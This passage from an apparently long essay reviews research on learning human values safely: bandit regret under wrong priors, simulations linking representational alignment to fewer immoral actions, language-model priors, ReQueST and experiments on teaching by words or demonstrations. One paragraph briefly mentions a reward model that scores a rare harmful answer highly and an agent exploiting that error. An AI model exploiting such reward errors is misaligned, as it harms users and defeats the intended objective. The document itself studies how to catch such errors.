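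Lattimore calls the results on favouring one action "elegant, but disappointing". With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, a learner without a favourite can keep its worst-case regret at around 316 for every action, ignoring constants. Lowering this to 100 for one action raises it to around 1,000 for another, and lowering it to 10 raises it to around 10,000 for another, which means losing everything in every round.

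*Causal Bandits* (2024) proves a similar trade-off for assumptions about what matters. Suppose a learner assumes that its actions affect the reward only through an observable variable with four possible values. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, relying fully on this assumption gives a regret of around 200 if it is true, but at least around 5,000 if it is false. Without the assumption, the regret is around 1,000 either way. So a learner that sees only the results of its own actions can't take full advantage of an instruction about which features matter and also keep its regret low if the instruction is wrong.

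The direction of an error can matter more than its size. In a simulation in *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026), a learner chose between actions, the best of which had a true average reward of 0.6 and the second best 0.5. It started with 500 old observations of each action and a limit on how far the old averages could be from the current ones. When the old data underestimated the best action but still allowed it to rank first, regret grew only logarithmically and stayed below that of a learner with no prior data, because the old data helped rule out the second-best action. When the old data ranked the second-best action first, the learner chose it in almost every round and its regret grew linearly.

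The harm was smaller when the old data came from a learner that had been trying to earn reward. That learner had mostly avoided the action that looked bad, so its data contained few misleading observations of that action. A wrong prior therefore does less harm when little data supports it.

### Small errors in the prior

A prior can also be slightly wrong about a whole population. Suppose an assistant serves many people, and 30% of them object to its reading their post, but its prior says 31%. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, calculated how much such an error costs on average over H rounds with each new person. They compared Thompson sampling with the wrong prior to Thompson sampling with the right one and proved that

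expected loss from the wrong prior ≤ 2 · H² · ε · B

ε is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to the same event. B is the largest possible gap in reward between two actions. In the example, ε is 0.01.

The H² factor arises because errors accumulate over rounds. In each round, the wrong prior adds at most 2ε to the chance that the two learners act differently, so the chance that they have diverged after H rounds is at most 2Hε. If they diverge, the loss is at most B in each of the H rounds, which bounds the expected loss by 2BH²ε.

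With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the loss over ten rounds is at most 2, out of a possible 10. Over 50 rounds the bound reaches 50, the most the learner could lose, so the bound is uninformative from then on. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 over 100 rounds, ε would have to be 0.00005. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for some pairs of priors the loss does grow with H² · ε, as long as the number of actions is much larger than H and ε is much smaller than 1/H. Methods that draw several candidates per round and act on the most promising one can be even more sensitive to a wrong prior, in proportion to the number of draws.

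In the very long run, a Bayesian learner usually recovers from a wrong prior as long as that prior gives the truth some weight, which researchers call a "grain of truth". Simchowitz and colleagues point out that eventual recovery is little help to a news site whose new visitors leave after a few recommendations. It also comes too late for a person whose assistant does its damage in the first week.

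An assistant can estimate the prior from the people it has already served. In the cases that Simchowitz and colleagues analysed, the number of people needed grows in proportion to 1/ε². Given the bound on the loss, keeping the guaranteed loss the same over twice as many rounds therefore takes 16 times as many people.

They tested the idea in simulations with six actions and ten rounds per episode. The true prior linked the actions in two groups of three, so the reward for one action gave information about the others in its group. A learner whose prior treated all six as unrelated soon fell behind learners that estimated the prior from earlier episodes. Estimating the links between actions improved results further, although it could take many episodes. The candy robot needs to know such links to generalize from candy to wallets. The results are somewhat better than a real system would achieve,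 because the plots show the best amount of initial exploration at each point, which a real system wouldn't know in advance.

### Language models as priors

Language models have no explicit weights on reward functions. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained to predict the next outcome can still serve as a prior. The model takes a description, such as a news headline, and the outcomes so far, then generates all the missing future outcomes one after another. The learner chooses the action that does best in these generated outcomes. Repeating this in every round works like Thompson sampling.

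The model must generate the whole sequence of outcomes, not just the next one. Suppose it predicts a 50% chance that someone will object if the assistant reads their post. This could mean that half of all people always object, or that everyone objects half of the time. The prediction for the first occasion is the same, but after one objection the assistant knows that the person will always object in the first case and has learned almost nothing in the second. Cai and colleagues found that methods which generate only the next outcome can have regret that grows linearly, so simple algorithms without a language model eventually beat them.

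They also proved that regret depends directly on how well the model predicts outcomes in existing data. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) explains that if the prior gives the best action too small a chance of being best, the learner may try it too rarely, and the average loss per round may never fall to zero. The penalty for imperfect predictions in this kind of bound grows with the square root of the model's excess prediction error, so halving the penalty requires cutting the error to a quarter. Cai and colleagues showed that this dependence is unavoidable in general.

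### When the truth is not among the candidates

If the prior gives the truth no weight, more feedback may not help. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies the long-run behaviour of Thompson sampling with two actions when all its candidates are wrong. In some cases, the evidence favours the same candidate whichever action the learner takes. The learner then settles on one action, which may be the worse one.

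In the *self-confirming* case, each action produces evidence for the candidate that recommends it. If an assistant starts by sending short messages, the person's reactions fit the theory that they like short messages. If it had started with long ones, the reactions would have fitted the theory that they like long messages. Two identical assistants serving the same person can therefore settle permanently on different behaviour because of early luck.

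In the *self-defeating* case, each action produces evidence against the candidate that recommends it. The learner never stops switching between the two actions, so it keeps taking the worse one some of the time.

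## Simulations that count harmful actions during learning

Proofs set upper limits on mistakes, but a real learner may make far fewer. A simulation can count the mistakes directly. Wynn and colleagues simulated agents learning human values and recorded how fast the agents learned and how many bad actions they took while learning.

The researchers rewrote 50 everyday situations from ETHICS, a public dataset of moral judgments, as actions an agent could choose. The actions include paying for a coffee, stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and refusing to pay a taxi driver after the ride. Twenty people rated the morality of each action from 0 to 100, and the average became the action's score. Other people rated the similarity of each of the 1,225 pairs of actions.

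A simulated agent then learned the scores by trial and error. Each of its 1,000 steps went as follows:

1. The simulation offers ten actions, drawn at random.
2. The agent predicts a score for each and picks one by Thompson sampling.
3. It receives the true score of that action, give or take about one point of random noise.
4. It updates its predictions. If the true score is below 50, the action counts as bad.

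Researchers call this a *bandit* problem because the agent sees only the result of the action it chose. During learning, the agent could take only 25 of the 50 actions. In a second phase, it chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

### How one penalty spreads to other actions

The agent's predictions depend on a *similarity matrix*, a table with one number for how alike each pair of actions is. Feedback changes the agent's estimates of the scores, but the matrix stays fixed during learning.

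Suppose scores are centred so that 0 is neutral, and each action has a similarity of 1 with itself. After seeing a single score, y, for one action, the agent predicts that another action will score y times their similarity. If taking candy scores −2 and its similarity to stealing the shopkeeper's quarter is 0.8 in the matrix, the agent predicts −1.6 for stealing the quarter and avoids it without trying it. If the similarity is only 0.1, the agent predicts −0.2 and may well steal the quarter to find out.

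With two past scores, y1 and y2, the simplest version of the formula in Wynn and colleagues' analysis becomes

prediction = s · (y1 + y2) / (1 + t)

Here s is the similarity of the new action to each of the old ones, and t is the similarity of the old ones to each other. The division keeps the agent from counting two nearly identical experiences twice. If both penalties were −2, s is 0.6 and t is 0.5, the prediction is −1.6. An agent that underrates s by 0.3 predicts −0.8, an error of 0.8. One that underrates t by 0.3 predicts −2.0, an error of 0.4. Under simplifying assumptions, Wynn and colleagues derived a general pattern in which misjudging how new actions relate to familiar ones causes larger errors than misjudging how familiar ones relate to each other.

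The similarity matrices came from 20 language models. Sixteen turn a text into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists gives the similarity. The other four, all GPT models, directly rated how related two actions are. Representational alignment was the Spearman correlation between a model's similarity ratings and people's. This correlation compares rankings and is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. The models' correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4 had the highest.

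### Synthetic runs

Before using human ratings, Wynn and colleagues ran more than 2,300 simulations with invented moral scores between −3 and 3. They built the perfectly aligned matrix from these scores, so actions with closer scores were more similar. To lower the alignment, they replaced the scores of some actions with random ones before computing the matrix. The table lists the correlations between representational alignment and three of the results for three kinds of learner.

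| Learner | Average score per step | Immoral actions | Steps to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 0.75 | −0.80 | −0.74 |
| Kernel regression | 0.71 | −0.75 | −0.72 |
| Gaussian process regression | 0.65 | −0.70 | −0.61 |

Agents with better-aligned matrices learned faster and took fewer immoral actions. They also tried fewer different actions before converging, as one would expect if they learn from each penalty to avoid similar actions.

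Below a certain level of alignment, the agents with a similarity matrix did worse than plain Thompson sampling, which treats every action as unrelated to the others. At those levels, the matrix gave the agents a misspecified prior about which actions are similar.

Two features of the set-up probably make these correlations stronger than they would be in a real system. The first is that actions marked as similar in the aligned matrix have nearly the same moral score, so a single penalty is enough to learn about both. Human judgments of similarity don't match moral scores as closely. Paying for a coffee and refusing to pay a taxi driver both concern payment, but most people would rate their morality very differently.

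Each run ended once the agent had picked the best available action five times in a row. An agent that converged sooner had less time to do anything immoral, so the set-up itself links faster learning to fewer immoral actions. The average score per step, which this problem affects less, also rose with alignment.

### Runs with human ratings

For the main experiment, Wynn and colleagues used the human scores and the 20 language models' matrices, with 100 runs per model. They also collected ratings of the same 50 actions for nine other values, such as fairness and honesty. If alignment makes learning safer, it should correlate negatively with the number of bad actions.

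| Value | Correlation with bad actions while learning | Correlation with bad actions on the 25 new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | −0.20 | −0.58 |
| Social status | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| Fairness | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Difficulty | −0.17 | +0.22 |
| Enjoyability | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Honesty | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Loyalty | +0.10 | −0.56 |
| Compassion | +0.13 | −0.56 |
| Morality | +0.14 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | +0.22 | −0.51 |

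The argument for speed is about the learning phase, where the link between alignment and bad actions is weak. A correlation of −0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in rank. For loyalty, compassion, morality and integrity, better-aligned agents took slightly more bad actions while learning.

Wynn and colleagues examined these four cases and found that the better-aligned agents took more actions that scored just below 50 but far fewer that scored near 0. The average score per step also rose with alignment for all ten values. Counting bad actions hides this because a count ignores how bad each action is, which is also why a count of mistakes can hide a large regret.

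The link is much stronger for the 25 new actions. The agent no longer learns while choosing among these, so it does better if it guesses well about actions it has never tried. As the theory predicts, alignment on pairs of one new and one familiar action mattered most. For morality, the average score on new actions correlated at 0.77 with alignment on those pairs, compared with 0.50 for alignment on pairs of familiar actions.

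Difficulty was the exception. Better-aligned agents learned it slightly more safely, but Wynn and colleagues found no significant benefit on new actions, and the measured correlation was in the opposite direction from the one expected. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on a person's own abilities for a shared sense of similarity to help. Difficulty is also an odd measure of safety, since a "bad" action in those runs is just one that people find easy.

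The evidence about language models is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Wynn and colleagues give values below 0.0001 for most of these correlations, but a correlation of 0.13 across 20 models could not be that significant. The tests presumably treat the 2,000 runs as independent, although those runs share only 20 matrices. In a further experiment, Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each model's matrix towards the human one, and every model's performance improved. This is better evidence that alignment itself causes the improvement.

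### A reward based on text length

Human-like similarity might help with any task, for instance because the human matrix contains less noise. Wynn and colleagues tested this with a trivial reward, the number of characters in an action's description, and a matching matrix in which descriptions of similar length count as similar. The table gives the number of bad actions in 1,000 steps.

| Reward | Learning, human matrix | Learning, length matrix | New actions, human matrix | New actions, length matrix |
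|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 38 | 594 | 18 | 438 |
| Fairness | 15 | 530 | 3 | 430 |
| Difficulty | 26 | 254 | 144 | 574 |
| Text length | 72 | 31 | 476 | 531 |

During learning, each matrix worked best for the reward it suited. The length matrix lost this advantage on new descriptions. Wynn and colleagues attribute the loss to the matrix's sensitivity to how the actions happened to be divided between the two phases.

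An agent with the length matrix kept choosing immoral actions more than half the time, despite 1,000 rounds of feedback on only 25 actions. A learner with a fixed representation can therefore stay in its error-prone period indefinitely. Many real systems can adjust their representations as they learn, but this simulation kept each agent's representation fixed to study the effect of each matrix.

### Chat models that hardly needed to learn

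In these runs, the language models supplied only the similarity ratings. Wynn and colleagues also had nine chat models make the choices themselves. In each prompt, they listed the actions taken so far with their rewards, then ten options, and asked the model to choose the option with the highest reward.

The chat models took almost no immoral actions. Most averaged less than one, and the worst averaged 2.9. Because these counts varied so little, the correlation between alignment and immoral actions was only −0.16. Another 28 models, which had not been trained as chatbots, refused to answer.

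The result is good news for safety, but it has little to do with fast learning. Developers had already trained the nine models on human preferences, so the models began with a very low error rate and had almost no error-prone period to shorten. Testing how they learn would require a person with unusual values, so that the models' first guesses are wrong.

*Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested something similar with a simple bandit task in which a language model chooses between labelled options. A classical algorithm finds the best option within a few turns and stays with it. Changing only the text of the labels moved language models from near-optimal choices to nearly the worst possible ones. Their expectations about the words sometimes outweighed the rewards they received. A model can thus do well in a test because its expectations happen to match the rewards, then fail without warning where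 they don't.

### Does the study isolate speed?

Alignment drives both speed and safety in Wynn and colleagues' simulations, so the simulations don't show whether faster learning itself reduces harm. Wynn and colleagues measured speed only in the synthetic runs. In the runs with human ratings, every agent had the same number of steps, and the results don't include time to convergence.

A direct test would keep the matrix fixed and change only how fast the agent can learn, for example by giving it feedback on one action in ten. The slower agent would very likely take more bad actions. But an agent can also learn faster by exploring more boldly, which leads it to take more bad actions. Suppose 15 of the 25 actions are bad. An agent that tries each action once knows every score after 25 steps, but has taken all 15 bad actions. A cautious agent that stays close to actions it knows to be good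 might take only three bad actions in 1,000 steps, but still not know half of the scores.

The task is also small enough to memorize. Because the feedback contains so little noise, an agent with no information about similarity could try each of the 25 actions once and remember the results. It would take at most 25 bad actions while exploring, plus one on any later step where all ten options are bad. The agent with the human matrix took about 38 bad actions when it learned morality. These simulations are therefore more useful for comparing matrices than for showing how few bad actions a learner needs to take. Similarity would matter more with thousands of possible actions, where an agent could not try each one.

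The feedback also differs from what a real user would give. The agent receives a precise score after each of its 1,000 actions, and Wynn and colleagues doubt that a person would give that much feedback. The scores are averages over 20 English-speaking raters in the United States, so the agent learns the opinion of a group rather than the values of the single person in the candy example.

### Bandits that start from a language model's guesses

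A language model can also supply guesses about what people will choose. In *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024) gave a language model short descriptions of invented people and asked which of two options each person would prefer. They trained a standard bandit learner on these answers, which act as a linguistic prior, then let it continue learning from real people's answers.

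The test with human data used a 2020 survey in which 1,970 Americans each made five choices between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. For each pair, the learner predicted which vaccine the person would accept, then received the person's actual choice. Regret was the number of wrong predictions. After 1,000 choices, learners that had started with 10,000 invented people had 19–20% less regret than one that had started from nothing. Results differed little among the four language models tested.

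For one of those models, GPT-3.5, the advantage shrank to 15% after 2,000 choices and 8% after all 9,855. The early gain remained, but the wrong guesses avoided at the start became a smaller share of all wrong guesses as both learners made more.

Another test, on ways of asking for charity donations, used GPT-4o to simulate the users. Invented answers from three other models reduced regret by 14–17%, and those from GPT-4o reduced it by 26%. The 26% figure is inflated because GPT-4o produced both the invented answers and the simulated users' responses.

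*Agentic-Priors* (2026) measures the benefit by how much feedback it saves. A language model estimates a person's likely trade-offs, such as how much they would pay for some feature, and the learner turns these estimates into a prior. Across seven datasets, the prior was as useful as answers from about 6 to 40 surveyed users. Most of its value came from the model's knowledge of the task rather than the individual, so even a small survey can replace it. But for an assistant's first users, a prior as useful as 40 people's answers could cover much of the error-prone period.

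### When the guesses are wrong

In *Jump Start or False Start?*, Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how bad the invented answers can get before they do harm. They used the same vaccine survey and two others, on immigration and holiday travel. In some runs they reversed a random share of the language model's answers before training the learner on them. The table shows how GPT-4o's answers changed regret in the vaccine survey, compared with starting without them.

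| Share of answers reversed | With 1,000 invented answers | With 10,000 invented answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% lower | 12% lower |
| 30% | 4% lower | 7% lower |
| 40% | 2% lower | 3% lower |
| 50% | 4% higher | 8% higher |
| 70% | 8% higher | 32% higher |

Increasing the number of invented answers tenfold added less than four percentage points to the benefit of a good prior, but made the worst prior about four times as harmful. The learner gives an invented answer as much weight as a real one, so it needs thousands of real answers to outweigh 10,000 wrong ones. This also explains the loss when 50% of the invented answers are reversed. Those answers contain no information about what people want, but they still make the learner confident, so it explores too little.

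The break-even point is just below 50% because a prior only needs to be slightly better than chance. If a language model matches people's choices 70% of the time, reversing 40% of its answers still leaves it right 54% of the time.

Replacing answers with random ones never made the learner clearly worse than starting from nothing, and Bayley and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise is relatively harmless. But the comparison with reversed answers is uneven because, when there are only two options, a random replacement matches the original answer half the time. Replacing 70% of the answers therefore reverses only about 35% of them, and the answers still helped when that share was reversed.

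A language model can be wrong about the same thing every time, so real errors aren't spread at random. Bayley and colleagues tried four language models on the three surveys, with three amounts of invented data and no added noise. The prior increased regret in 7 of these 36 combinations, by at most about 2.5%. Only three of the increases were clearly distinguishable from zero, all on the travel survey. It also took fewer errors to make the prior harmful on the travel survey than on the vaccine survey. With 30% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 10,000 answers reversed, regret on the travel survey was already 1.7% higher than without a prior.

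The benefit tracked a measure that Bayley and colleagues call prior error, the distance between the weights a learner infers from the invented answers and those it infers from real people's answers. Within each survey, ranking the four models by this distance gave the same order as ranking them by how much they helped with 10,000 answers. But computing the distance requires human answers, which a new system lacks. A check may also go out of date when a model is updated. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from about nine months before, gave consistently larger benefits than the version in the main tests.

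An average can hide which people the errors affect. The immigration survey asked people which of two applicants they would admit. If a language model's answers favour some groups over others, a learner that starts from those answers will discriminate from its first decision, before anyone has given feedback. Alamdari and colleagues warn about such biases, as do Bayley and colleagues. Alamdari and colleagues also point out that their method learns the order of people's preferences but not how strong they are, so it can't tell an annoying recommendation from a dangerous one.

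### Limiting how much the learner trusts the model

Since false confidence causes much of the harm, one precaution is to give the prior less weight. *ParetoBandit* (2026) studied this for a system that sends each request to one of several language models. The system's prior comes from earlier performance data, not from human values, but the learning problem is similar. One test used an inverted prior, in which the cheapest model looks best and the best model looks worst. If the prior has little weight, real feedback outweighs it within tens of observations. A low weight therefore limits the harm from a bad prior, but it also limits the benefit from a good one, as one would expect from the proofs about hedging.

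The language model's own uncertainty estimates don't solve the problem. In *Agentic-Priors*, they were far too narrow, and the method sets the spread of the prior without them. A learner that relied on them would hold on to wrong guesses for too long.

Another approach adjusts trust in the prior as feedback arrives. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats a language model's predicted rewards as extra observations and weights them by how well calibrated they are. On a news recommendation dataset, this cut regret by 19% when the prompt was written for the task. With a generic prompt, the same method increased regret on both that dataset and a second one, despite the weighting.

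### Learning from hypothetical behaviour

All the learners so far in this section find out about bad actions by taking them, unless their prior warns them. Some could instead ask about actions that nobody has taken. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method called ReQueST that learns a reward function almost entirely in this way, before the agent begins its task:

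1. The system records what happens when an agent acts at random in a training environment, and fits a model that predicts the results of actions. No person takes part in this step.
2. It uses the model to invent short sequences of behaviour.
3. A person labels each step of a sequence as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The system fits a reward function to the labels, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until the reward function settles.
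5. Only then does an agent start to act on the learned reward.

ReQueST's effectiveness depends mostly on which sequences it chooses in step 2. It searches for four kinds, including sequences on which several copies of the reward model disagree, because labelling them is likely to change the model, and sequences unlike any the person has labelled before. It also searches for sequences with the highest predicted reward, because if the person judges one of these to be terrible, the label reveals an error that the agent would have exploited. In the earlier example, a language model learns to give a rare harmful answer because the reward model scores it at +10. A search of this kind could find that answer before training made it common.

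The last kind of sequence has the lowest predicted reward. These sequences show the person what the system currently rates as dangerous. They also supply examples of unsafe situations, which are rare in ordinary data from any agent that behaves well.

Hypothetical situations can also distinguish reward functions that agree in every situation the agent normally meets. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with a runaway train that can stay on its track or switch to another. Suppose that in ordinary training situations, one of the tracks is always empty or the current track has fewer people. Someone who wants to minimize deaths and someone who thinks it wrong to steer the train towards anyone would then make the same choices. They disagree only if the current track has more people and the other has at least one, so that is the case to ask about. Similarly, the coffee robot, which couldn't tell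 whether a person wanted the kitchen or liked turning left, could ask about an imaginary building with the kitchen on the right.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on three tasks: recognizing handwritten digits, moving through a two-dimensional space with unsafe regions, and a car racing game. In the navigation task, the system learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one after it started acting. Agents trained with earlier methods learned to recognize none of the unsafe states and failed 75% of the time.

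This safety doesn't depend on how little feedback the system needs. If it had needed ten times as many labels, the person would have done ten times as much work, but the agent would have entered no more unsafe states while it learned the reward. Well-chosen questions may also reduce the number of labels needed, which Reddy and colleagues wanted because labeling takes a person's time.

Step 1 of the method can itself cause harm, because the agent acts at random. This is harmless in simulation, but a robot doing the same in a real kitchen could break things or injure someone before anyone had labelled anything. Reddy and colleagues suggest that safe expert demonstrations could replace the random behaviour. But a model fitted only to safe demonstrations would probably be worse at predicting dangerous situations, which are the ones the person most needs to see.

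The invented sequences also have to be realistic. ReQueST includes a setting that trades realism against information. The person may see sequences that make no sense if the setting favours information too strongly, but the interesting cases never come up if it favours realism too strongly. Because every unsafe step has the same fixed reward, the system learns which situations are unsafe but not which are worse, so an agent forced to choose between scratching a door and hitting a pedestrian would have no reason to prefer scratching the door.

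## Experiments in which people teach by words, examples or choices

Most simulations of value learning replace the person with a program that answers every question, sees what the learner sees and never omits anything important. People forget things and can only describe what they notice, so how much a learner gains from one message, demonstration or choice depends on the teacher as well as on the type of feedback.

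Most experiments with human teachers measure how accurate the learner has become. This is enough to compare types of feedback, but experiments that test the speed argument also have to record what goes wrong during learning.

### Showing and telling

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, compared words with demonstrations in a game played by 164 pairs of people. The learner has eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The shapes lie in four clusters, and the learner has time to visit only one. The learner can see the shapes but not their points. Circles add points, squares subtract them and triangles do nothing, while the colour determines how many points are added or subtracted.

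After each of ten rounds, a teacher who knew the points could help. Some teachers typed messages, and others replayed the round while the learner watched. In both groups, some teachers could also see the learner's colours and shapes, but the rest saw only the points. The table gives the learners' average total scores.

| Teaching method | Teacher saw colours, shapes and points | Teacher saw only points |
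|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, and people who could see the points themselves averaged 168. If 168 is the score for acting on the true values from the start, playing without a teacher led to a regret of 109 points. Messages from a teacher who shared the learner's view reduced this to 68, and demonstrations to between 63 and 70. Messages from a teacher who saw only the points didn't reduce it.

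Teachers who shared the learner's view could state rules about colour and shape, which stayed true in every later round. Teachers who saw only the points had to refer to places on the screen or to what the learner had just done. For example, a message that the top left corner was best did little to help the learner in the next round, when the shapes had moved.

Teachers who demonstrated didn't have this problem, because most of them played as well as they could. The learner could then connect their choices to colours and shapes that they couldn't see. The same can happen with people and robots. A cook who judges by smell when a pan is ready can't explain this to a robot that has no sense of smell. But if the robot watches the cook take pans off the heat, it may learn to link those moments to the temperatures it measures.

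### Harder rules

However, demonstrations conveyed less detail. In the 2020 game, learners who watched demonstrations mostly learned that circles were good. Only learners who got messages from a teacher with the same view gave the right weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape.

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested whether words gain an advantage as the rule gets more complicated. In the first experiment, 208 pairs played a similar game with eight kinds of object, each worth +1 or −1, which differed in colour, shape and whether they were filled. The easiest rule depended on one feature. For example, all blue objects might be worth +1. The intermediate rule depended on two, so filled pink objects and hollow blue ones might be worth +1. The hardest rule depended on all three. After ten rounds, the learners stated the value of each kind of object.

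Learners taught in words did better overall than those taught by demonstration, and their advantage grew as the rule got harder. The regression coefficients imply that their odds of getting an object's value right were about 1.2 times those of the demonstration group under the easiest rule, 2.3 times under the intermediate one and 3.6 times under the hardest.

One sentence can give the value of all eight kinds of object. A demonstration only shows that certain objects are good, so the learner has to guess the rule. Sumers and colleagues found that learners who watched demonstrations tended to guess a simpler rule than the true one, although the evidence that they differed from learners taught in words was weak (p = 0.045). Many household rules have the intermediate form, such as keeping the window open when the heating is off and shut when it is on. A robot that watched someone follow this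 rule during a warm week would probably learn to always keep the window open.

A second experiment, with 284 pairs, again hid the objects' features from some of the teachers. As in the 2020 game, this badly hurt teaching in words and had little effect on demonstrations. Teachers who couldn't see the features could still teach the easiest rule in words by the end. Their learners ended up knowing about as much as those who had watched demonstrations, but scored fewer points over the ten rounds because they made worse mistakes along the way. A test given only at the end would have missed this difference.

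### Teachers that had to invent a language

Adults who teach in words rely on a vocabulary they already share with the learner. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, removed this advantage by training pairs of neural networks that started without any language. The teacher network receives the point value of each colour and shape. The student network has to pick the best of three objects, which the teacher doesn't see.

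In one version, the teacher sends ten initially meaningless symbols from a set of 80. In the other, it sends two examples, each showing three objects and the best choice among them. The researchers then tested the pairs on point values not used in training.

With three colours and three shapes, the students that received examples did better. With four or more of each, the students that received symbols did better, and their lead widened as the number of each rose to six. Two examples are a reasonable sample of the 84 possible in the smallest game, but a tiny fraction of the 7,140 in the largest. The number of useful general statements, such as "red is good", grows much more slowly.

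The symbols came to express general statements. When Yu and colleagues trained a teacher on only 5% of the possible point values, it used just two messages. An analysis suggested that each message from a better-trained teacher roughly meant that certain colours and shapes were likely to be good. Students of the poorly trained teachers still did well above chance when taught with symbols, but no better than chance with examples.

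So shared conventions are probably not the only reason words work better than examples on hard tasks. The success of examples on the easiest task is less informative. With three colours and three shapes, there are only 36 ways to assign the points, and the networks seem to have memorized the ones they trained on instead of developing a language that worked for new ones. People already have such a language, and the human pairs did about equally well with words and demonstrations under the easiest rule.

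The simulation also provides little evidence about how fast a language can be learned, since each pair of networks trained on 128,000 games. Both networks worked with the same colours and shapes, so the simulation didn't include the mismatch that made messages useless in the 2020 game.

### Adding an instruction to a demonstration

A teacher can also combine demonstrations with instructions. In *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, Yu and Mooney (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to put objects into containers. The robot learned from about 40,000 demonstrations of 198 tasks, then attempted 102 new tasks. It succeeded 20.8% of the time when given one demonstration of the new task, 17.1% with one instruction and 25.8% with both.

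Yu and Mooney then gave the version without instructions more demonstrations of each new task. With 50 more per task, or about 5,000 in total, its success rate reached 26.1%, so one instruction per task helped about as much as 50 more demonstrations. This figure is rough because 25 more demonstrations per task gave 24.6%, and the results varied by two or three percentage points between runs.

The instruction was valuable because Yu and Mooney designed the tasks to be ambiguous. If someone puts a cup into a red container at the front left and the containers are then moved, the robot can't tell whether to choose the red container, the one at the front or the one on the left. An instruction that mentions the red container resolves this. The demonstration in turn helps with names of objects that the robot has never come across. If a demonstration is less ambiguous, an instruction should save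 fewer further demonstrations.

Combining demonstrations with instructions saved a lot of teaching, but the robot still failed about three times in four, so its error-prone period was far from over. A program produced the demonstrations and the instructions came from a template, so the experiment doesn't show how well ordinary people would teach.

### Advice and deaths in video games

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether words make learning both faster and safer. In the experiment, 120 people played unfamiliar video games in which they had to find out what the coloured squares on the screen did. Touching some of the squares was fatal. Each person played five of the ten games, with 15 lives to complete four levels of each. A third of the players had no advice, a third read advice from an earlier human player, and a third read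 advice from a computer model that had played the game.

Advice from people reduced the median number of attempts players needed from 4 to 2.25. Colas and colleagues also scored each player from 0 to 1, based on how many levels they completed and how quickly. Human advice raised this score by 0.12 and the computer model's advice raised it by 0.15, a difference that could be due to chance.

Advice also reduced harm. In four of the games, human and computer players who had been warned about dangers died 37% to 67% less often. In a game where players have to combine objects to make tools, those who had been told this found the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster.

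These results support the speed argument, but speed and safety aren't independent in this experiment. Players lose a life whenever they fail a level, so anyone who needs fewer attempts also loses fewer lives. A warning can also prevent deaths without making the player learn faster. In terms of the worked example at the start, a warning lowers the starting error rate, while an explanation of how the game works makes the rate fall faster. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

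The warnings alone may not explain the reduction in deaths, either. Each player received the advice of one randomly chosen earlier player, and people who wrote warnings may have written better advice in general. Longer messages and detailed explanations of how to win were especially helpful. In games that mainly required quick reactions, advice made little difference to people, who already knew what to do but couldn't do it fast enough.

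About 11% of the messages contained errors. In one game, a human player and the computer model were both wrongly warned about harmless green blocks. Neither touched a green block in the first three attempts, while other players did so about five times on average. A false warning is hard to correct because a learner that avoids green blocks never finds out that they are safe. A false reassurance is easier to correct, but the learner discovers the error by being harmed. In a game, that harm may be only the loss of one life, but outside games it is often more serious.

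The computer model treats advice as evidence about the rules of the game. It keeps 20 candidate sets of rules and uses Bayes' rule to weight them by both the advice and events in the game. A language model estimates how probable the advice is under each set by predicting what someone who believed those rules would write. Advice to avoid yellow is more likely from someone who believes that yellow kills, so it raises the weight of rules under which yellow kills. With human advice, the model's median number of attempts fell from 2.5 to 1.25. Advice doesn't exclude any set of rules, so later experience can outweigh a mistake in it, but only if the model gathers that experience. The model also can't judge whether an adviser is reliable, an ability Colas and colleagues consider necessary for handling bad advice.

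The advice came from players who had lost lives learning it. In a further simulation, ten copies of the model played one after another with only two lives each, and each passed advice to the next. Later players did better than the first in the eight games it hadn't already mastered, though performance occasionally dropped in two of them. An assistant with many users could similarly learn from one person's complaint and avoid repeating the mistake with others.

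Advice works in the game because yellow squares are deadly to every player, but one person may object to something that another wants. The players were learning facts about a game and its goal, so the experiment shows that advice can make exploration safer, but not that it does the same when learning a particular person's values.

### Correcting what the system has inferred

A choice shows what a person prefers but not why. Someone who picks one film over another may like its humour, its director or its length. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use a language model to narrow down the reasons:

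1. The language model reads pairs of options and writes down reasons why someone might choose each.
2. It condenses these reasons into ten named features, such as privacy and tradition for moral dilemmas, or suspense and humour for films.
3. It compares options on each feature. From these comparisons, the system works out how to calculate the ten features from the 4,096 numbers that a text encoder assigns to each option.
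4. The system learns a person's preferences as ten weights, one for each feature, with the usual Bradley–Terry formula.

A short list of named features reduces the feedback a learner needs, as the proofs about prior knowledge show. It also lets the system show people what it has inferred so that they can correct it.

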